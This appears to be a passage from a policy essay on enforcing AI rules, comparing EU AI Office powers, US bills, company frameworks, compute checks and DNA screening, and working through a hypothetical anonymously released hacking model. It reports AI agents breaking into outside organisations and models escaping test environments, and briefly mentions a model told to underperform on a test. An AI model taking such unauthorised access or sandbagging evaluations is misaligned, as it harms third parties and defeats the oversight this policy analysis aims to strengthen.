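Companies that make DNA to order also have to choose between checking for listed sequences and judging what a sequence does. Many compare each order with sequences from known toxins and dangerous pathogens. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), a team led by Microsoft researchers, tested whether AI could defeat such comparisons. They used openly available protein design tools to produce more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern. The variants had new sequences but might work like the originals. The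 researchers worked only on computers and made none of the proteins.

Existing screening programs missed many of the variants. After developers updated them, the programs caught about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work. So an artifact-based control failed against re-derived proteins, but its operators closed much of the gap once someone had shown it to them. The results have also added to calls for screening by function, which would assess what a protein is likely to do even if it resembles nothing on a list.

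Functional screening has the same weakness as a capability test. Software can only predict what an unfamiliar protein does, and the surest way to find out is to make it, which is what the screening is meant to prevent. But DNA companies have an advantage over AI regulators because they see each order before they make anything, whereas Acorn's maker can release the model without showing it to anyone first.

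## Whether the alternatives can be enforced

A DNA synthesis company can refuse a dangerous order because it handles every order it fills. AI regulators rarely have that advantage. To enforce a rule, they have to find someone responsible for the model, prove that this person or company broke the rule, and be able to stop or punish them. Rules on capabilities, developers and uses are difficult to enforce at different steps in this process.

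### The European Commission's powers

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes its escalating powers. The office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require the provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum only for companies with a turnover above €500 million.

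The detailed procedure gives testers much of what a capability test needs. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials ask for the source code, the weights and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. They can also make the provider switch off logging so that it can't record their tests. With the weights, they could in principle fine-tune a model they suspect of hiding its abilities. If the danger is urgent and there is initial evidence of an infringement, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. It can also reopen a closed case if the model's risks change significantly, which helps when developers add tools or training later.

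Each of these steps requires a provider the Commission can contact. The amended Act, in a version marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Providers outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, according to The Next Web, and refusing to provide information or blocking an evaluation can bring a separate fine.

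The office is small for this job. Before the office's powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported that it had over 140 staff, about 40 of whom worked on AI safety. Christoph says that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models. The Commission must also consider whether an expert has had a contract with any provider in the previous 12 months, which may count against many of those who are qualified.

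### What the Commission has done with them

In August the Commission asked more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia about their safety and security measures and how they train their models. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, calls the requests the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act. In its official answers, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool of choice and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

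During tests that summer, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). In early December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

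These inquiries concern capability only indirectly, because the Commission is asking how the companies contained models whose hacking ability made them dangerous, and how they assessed the risks. Both companies' leading models have almost certainly passed the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, so officials don't have to prove what a model can do before the duties apply. The capability trigger would be properly tested if the Commission found, evaluated and designated a model below that threshold, but none of its reported actions so far has done this.

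The inquiries may also fail because the Act exempts research, and both break-ins happened during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asks whether the law covers models that escape from a test environment. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess the risks of internal research. If a court disagreed, the Commission would have strong powers over a model's release but weak ones before it, when these models did their damage.

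Enforcement will probably be slow. Christoph's closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, whose duties for the largest online platforms began in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months, but none of the Commission's early cases led to a fine in the first year. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by about four to eight months, so a year-long investigation of a closed model could end after anyone can download an equally capable one.

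According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), providers of models placed on the market before August 2, 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply with the EU AI Act. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, early enough to qualify for this deadline. US pressure may delay enforcement further, since President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law.

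### American orders and bills

The US government has moved faster, with less legal backing. The Commerce Department relied on its existing export powers when it sent the June 2026 letter that led Anthropic to switch off two models, and no statute set a capability test. An executive order the same month offered developers a voluntary 30-day review but gave officials no authority to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

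Two people told CNBC that by July the Trump administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models. CNBC's report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), also cites a White House official who denied that the government approves releases. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finalised a testing framework in August but did not publish it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement de facto licensing and says it is unclear which models it covers.

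An unpublished rule can work on a few large companies that want the government's goodwill. But a small developer that has never heard from the White House can't follow it, and outsiders can't tell whether officials apply it evenly.

Three proposals before Congress would put such powers into law. In Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, the comparison looks like this:

| Proposal | Who would test models | What the government could do |
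|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set binding standards, block releases and limit how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Refuse approval, which every advanced model would need before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |

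The SAFE AI Act would avoid the gap in the EU's powers by having evaluators test models before companies used them internally, as well as before release. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If the lag between closed and open models stays the same as in 2026, the models that prompted the bill would have open-weight equivalents by then.

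None of the three is law, and passing any of them will be difficult. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A Senate draft described that month would have combined a power to block models with an override of state AI laws, which the three December proposals avoid (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Companies are lobbying too. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, says a draft bill Anthropic circulated would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today.

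Officials' power to block a model also depends on what they have to prove. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Congresswoman Trahan, 2026) defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to one of several kinds of incident, such as the release of a biological weapon. The incident had to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A company could accept every test score and still dispute that such an incident was foreseeable. That defence might be strong, given the trial in which AI did not measurably help novices with laboratory work.

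### Whether companies follow their own frameworks

While Congress debates, most American capability-based rules are still the companies' own frameworks. There is little evidence that shows whether companies follow them, and much of it comes from the companies. For example, Anthropic disclosed the weaknesses in its 2024 tests. A company that admits a lapse may be more careful than one that reports none, so counting published lapses would be a poor way to compare companies.

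Companies can also change a rule before they break it. In February 2026, Anthropic loosened its commitment to pause, and OpenAI began rewriting its framework before it classified Astra. Both companies gave reasons, and some of the old rules probably were unworkable. But a fair study of compliance would have to compare each decision with the version in force at the time, and assess separately whether the rules had become weaker.

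In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, and more than a dozen other organisations wrote to the Senate that neither lawmakers nor the public had "any meaningful insight" into whether companies kept their own commitments (ARI 2026). The signatories want binding standards and did not measure compliance, but they are right that outsiders depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. Better evidence may come soon, because the SI Force, a White House body, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

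California has made part of the voluntary system enforceable. Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own published framework breaks the law. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company covered by this duty. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, since they can be penalized for breaking the commitments they publish.

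### Rules on developers

A rule on developers avoids some of these problems because officials don't have to test a model before the duties begin. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's 2025 proposal for the Carnegie Endowment, officials would only have to show that a company spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A company of that size has accounts, investors and offices, so it is easy to find and has a lot to lose.

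This approach also fits the break-ins of summer 2026, because the duties would cover all of the company's conduct, including its experiments. Nobody would have to argue about whether an unreleased model was on the market. A legislature could still weaken the rule by exempting research, as the EU did.

SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million, so a laboratory that had raised billions of dollars but sold nothing would avoid them, while a spending test would cover it. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors also chose a spending test, which Congressman Obernolte's office described in a press release as a way to spare smaller developers from red tape.

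That exemption is also the main objection to developer-based rules. The hypothetical student Acorn cost its maker about $500,000, including the answers from Oak, and Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger is about 2,000 times that amount. A trigger low enough to include Acorn would also cover a huge number of startups and university groups. A foreign distiller that exceeded the trigger might still ignore the law if it had no customers, staff or money in the country.

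Developer-based rules can still reach Acorn through the company that made its teacher, Oak. If that company spends more than $1 billion a year, the law could require it to check its customers and look for distillation. The company could then no longer choose to keep selling to distillers. This wouldn't help with a student model whose teacher was an open-weight model.

It may also be tolerable for the rule to miss Acorn if it gives governments early warning from the biggest spenders, who tend to reach new dangerous capabilities first.

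### Rules on uses and points of harm

Rules on uses apply regardless of which model someone used or where it came from. Under the Texas bill on hiring, an employer would have had the same duties whether it used Acorn or Oak. Regulators could have easily found the employer and checked its records to see what it did. Such rules work well for legitimate businesses but add little against criminals, because hacking and making weapons are already illegal.

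Liability gives developers a reason to be careful before anyone is hurt. The SAFE AI Act would make them liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. To enforce this, a court would have to find a defendant, connect the harm to the model and collect the money. The threat is strongest against rich companies. A developer that spent $500,000 could never pay for $1 billion in damage, so it has little more to fear from a large disaster than from a moderate one. If a criminal deliberately used Acorn to attack a hospital, the attack might not count as an unintended action by the model.

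President Biden's order, since revoked, required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. Ansari considers this requirement a working precedent for customer checks. Ansari also describes a proposal in which providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total reached a set fraction of a compute threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

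Acorn's training would take about 330,000 hours on A100 chips at their rated speed, or around 820,000 at 40% of that speed. A warning set at half the EU's threshold for systemic risk would come at about 4.4 million hours, so Acorn wouldn't trigger it. A warning at, say, 300,000 hours would catch Acorn but also a lot of ordinary research, and the developer could avoid it by renting from four companies and staying under the limit at each. Ansari identifies this kind of splitting as the main difficulty, since a customer refused by one provider can turn to others or to another country.

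Screening DNA orders comes later still, when someone is already trying to get the material for a weapon, but it can stop them before they have it. A screener doesn't need to know whether the sequence came from Acorn, a stolen model or a textbook. Hacking has no equivalent checkpoint. An attacker with a model and a computer may not have to order anything, so the last defence is the target's own security.

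### An anonymous release from abroad

Suppose a group outside the EU and the United States buys Oak's answers through a reseller, trains Acorn to break into networks, and posts the weights on several websites under a false name. Thousands of people download them in the first week.

Acorn is easy to test under a capability-based rule because anyone can download it. Testers don't need an order for access, and they can fine-tune and test it for as long as they like. Suppose it takes over the simulated network in six out of ten attempts. Officials would then know more about Acorn than about many closed models. But the EU's designation power covers models that match the most advanced ones in capability or impact, and a model that is good only at hacking may not qualify.

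Even if it does, the Commission has nobody to send its findings to. It must give a provider at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings before a fine, while Acorn, which takes up 30 gigabytes at one byte per weight, can be copied in 40 minutes over a 100-megabit connection. The Commission can issue urgent measures sooner, but an order to withdraw the model works only if someone obeys it, and the group couldn't retrieve the copies even if it wanted to.

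Other rules have their own difficulties with Acorn:

| Rule | Whom officials or victims must find | What they must show | What they can do after the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU designation by capability | The provider | Acorn matches the most advanced models in capability or impact | Warn the public, and fine the group if they ever identify it |
| American licence or blocking order | The developer | Acorn needed approval or is too dangerous | Punish the group if they can reach it |
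| Rule on large developers | A company above the trigger | Its spending or revenue | Nothing, because the group is too small |
| Liability | Someone with money | They are legally responsible for the harm | Sue businesses that used Acorn carelessly |
| Criminal law | The attacker | The attack itself | Prosecute, usually afterwards |
| DNA screening, if Acorn's skill were in biology | The DNA supplier | The order is dangerous | Refuse the order |

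The websites that host the files are easier to find than the group. A separate law could require them to remove Acorn, and speed would matter a lot. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop weights from spreading if only a limited group has them, but that verifying nobody had made another copy would be extremely difficult. After thousands of downloads, governments would have to control the computers that can run the model. Acorn would fit on one A100, and Barnett notes that even a model that takes 10,000 or more chips to train may need only a few to run.

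Deterrence is weak too. A €15 million fine would be about 30 times what the group spent, but if the group puts its chance of being caught at 1%, the expected fine is only €150,000, and a group with no assets might not worry about even that.

Switching from a compute threshold to a capability test therefore wouldn't give officials more control over Acorn once its weights are public. The switch is more useful when the developer is a known company. If a firm with European customers had released Acorn under its own name, the Commission could use the capability test to fine the firm, demand safeguards on the version it hosts and discourage it from publishing a stronger successor, even though Acorn used too little compute to pass the threshold for systemic risk.

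### Combining the rules

The anonymous group was easiest to find while it was still buying Oak's answers and computing, because both purchases leave records. Such records have sometimes been enough for Anthropic to identify distillers behind false accounts. A law that required large developers and cloud companies to verify big customers, and to compare suspicious accounts with each other, would give officials a chance to act before the weights existed. Comparing accounts would expose customers who split their purchases.

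These checks aren't independent, because a convincing false identity that fools Oak's maker will probably fool a cloud company too. If each caught half of all distillers, the share getting past both would therefore probably be higher than the quarter expected if their failures were unrelated.

A compute filter followed by capability tests is probably the most practical combination for developers who can be found. Suppose developers release 500 models in a year, and ten have a dangerous skill. Forty of the 500 exceed the compute threshold, including eight of the dangerous ten. If the tests were perfect, testing only those 40 would find the eight. Testing the other 460 would find the remaining two, or one for every 230 tests.

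A second filter could reduce the number of tests needed to find each dangerous model. If 50 of the smaller models were distilled from models above the threshold, and both of the remaining dangerous ones were among them, testing those 50 would take 25 tests per discovery. These numbers are invented, but they show why a regulator might want to know which models a model was distilled from, even if the final decision depends on capability. An honest developer could name the teacher model in a sentence, but a dishonest one would leave it out, and officials would then need records from the teacher's maker or a reliable test for distillation.

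Insiders can also help. When enforcement began, the European Commission opened a secure channel for people who work with AI providers to report violations (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). An employee who knows that a company trained on Oak's answers, or told its model to do badly on a test, could provide evidence that outside testers are unlikely to find.

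A developer-based rule could be combined with these filters fairly easily. The developers that spend the most would have to give evaluators access during development, protect their models' outputs and report incidents, while smaller developers' models would be tested only if a filter picked them out. The combined rules would be more complex, because a company might have to work out its spending, its compute and which earlier models its own derive from to learn which duties it has. The AI Office, with about 40 people working on safety, would struggle to check all three.

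Officials would also need a plan for models they failed to stop. They could test each strong open-weight model within days of its release and share the results privately with the people who have to defend against it. Software companies could learn from Acorn's results which kinds of flaw it finds most easily and fix those first, even though nobody could recall the model.
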